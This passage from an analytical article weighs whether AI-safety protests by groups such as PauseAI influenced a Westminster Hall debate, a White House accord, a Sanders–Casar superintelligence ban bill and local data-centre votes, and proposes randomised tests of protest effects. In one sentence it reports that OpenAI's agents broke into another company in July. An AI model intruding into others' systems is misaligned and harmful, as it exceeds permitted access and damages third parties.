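PauseAI's British chapter can show a much more direct link between its work and events in Parliament. Miller says the chapter proposed the December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the DeepMind letter spoke. But debates in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, don't change the law, and the chapter secured this one by lobbying rather than marching. The government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI earlier that year to stay closer to the Trump administration, and the debate isn't known to have changed that decision.

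It's harder to find a link between protests and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Marchers had also asked for independent auditors in March, but to check that companies had stopped, whereas the accord's auditors will examine companies that are carrying on.

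The administration had plenty of other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, more than 1,200 people at AI companies had written to Washington, and Hassabis had asked for a watchdog. Protesters may have added to the alarm, but the accord would probably have been much the same without them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to what protesters want, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine *Reason*. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Ban RSI brought nearly the same demand to Anthropic that month.

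The similarity isn't strong evidence of influence, because politicians and protesters follow the same news and listen to many of the same experts. Sanders had also criticised large technology companies for years. Neither sponsor is known to have said that protests persuaded him, which would be much better evidence. Introducing a bill is far easier than passing it. Platformer reported that by March 2026 pro-AI political committees had raised almost $200 million, more than double what groups in favour of regulation had raised.

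### The data-centre votes

Opponents of data centres have won far more than any group that protests against frontier AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Political Wire*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These campaigners had an advantage because they only had to persuade the voters of one town or county, and the result could directly restrict construction there. Another advantage was that their supporters expected to benefit personally. The news site *Capital B* reported that opponents of construction talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Residents can worry about these without having a view on superintelligence.

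Some opponents of data centres had protested as well as voted. About 200 marched on Virginia's state capital in February 2026, for example. The votes are therefore decent evidence that local organising works, but not that PauseAI or Stop AI contributed much. If anything, opponents of data centres helped the campaign against frontier AI, since they seem to have increased turnout at Stop the AI Race's July march.

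The votes in American towns resemble the European campaign against genetically modified crops in that many separate governments could each say no. But the European rules eventually covered a whole market, while a company that loses a vote in one town can try the next. The measures may make computing power slower or more expensive to add, but the votes were not about whether companies should train stronger models. A company short of computing power could limit customers' use before it gave up training.

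### What would count as proof?

Good evidence that a protest worked would have to rule out other explanations for the change. An internal email in which a Google manager recommended early testing to avoid another letter from politicians would more or less settle whether outside pressure changed DeepMind's testing. Lawsuits sometimes make such emails public. Public praise from a chief executive would be weaker evidence, because companies want to appear responsive.

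Protesters could also make a demand that nobody else is making and see whether a company meets it. PauseAI came close to doing this when it asked Google for the exact dates of each outside test. Neither the press nor regulators were publicly asking Google for those dates, so if Google had started publishing them, PauseAI could have claimed credit with some confidence.

Comparing companies chosen at random for protest with those left alone would be better still. With six leading developers, for example, campaigners could draw three names at random and protest only against those. If three of the six later made the same concession, the chance that they would be the three targets by luck alone is one in 20. But six companies are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and developers copy one another, so a protest that changed one might change the others too.

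Politicians are easier to study because there are more of them. PauseAI's British chapter could divide the 650 MPs into two random halves, ask volunteers to email only one half about its next letter, and count the signatures from each. If 6% of the MPs who got emails signed and 2% of the others did, that would be about 20 signatures against 7, a gap that chance would rarely produce. This would test only the effect of emails. To test marches, organisers could hold rallies in a random half of a list of suitable towns and see whether those towns' MPs were more likely to sign.
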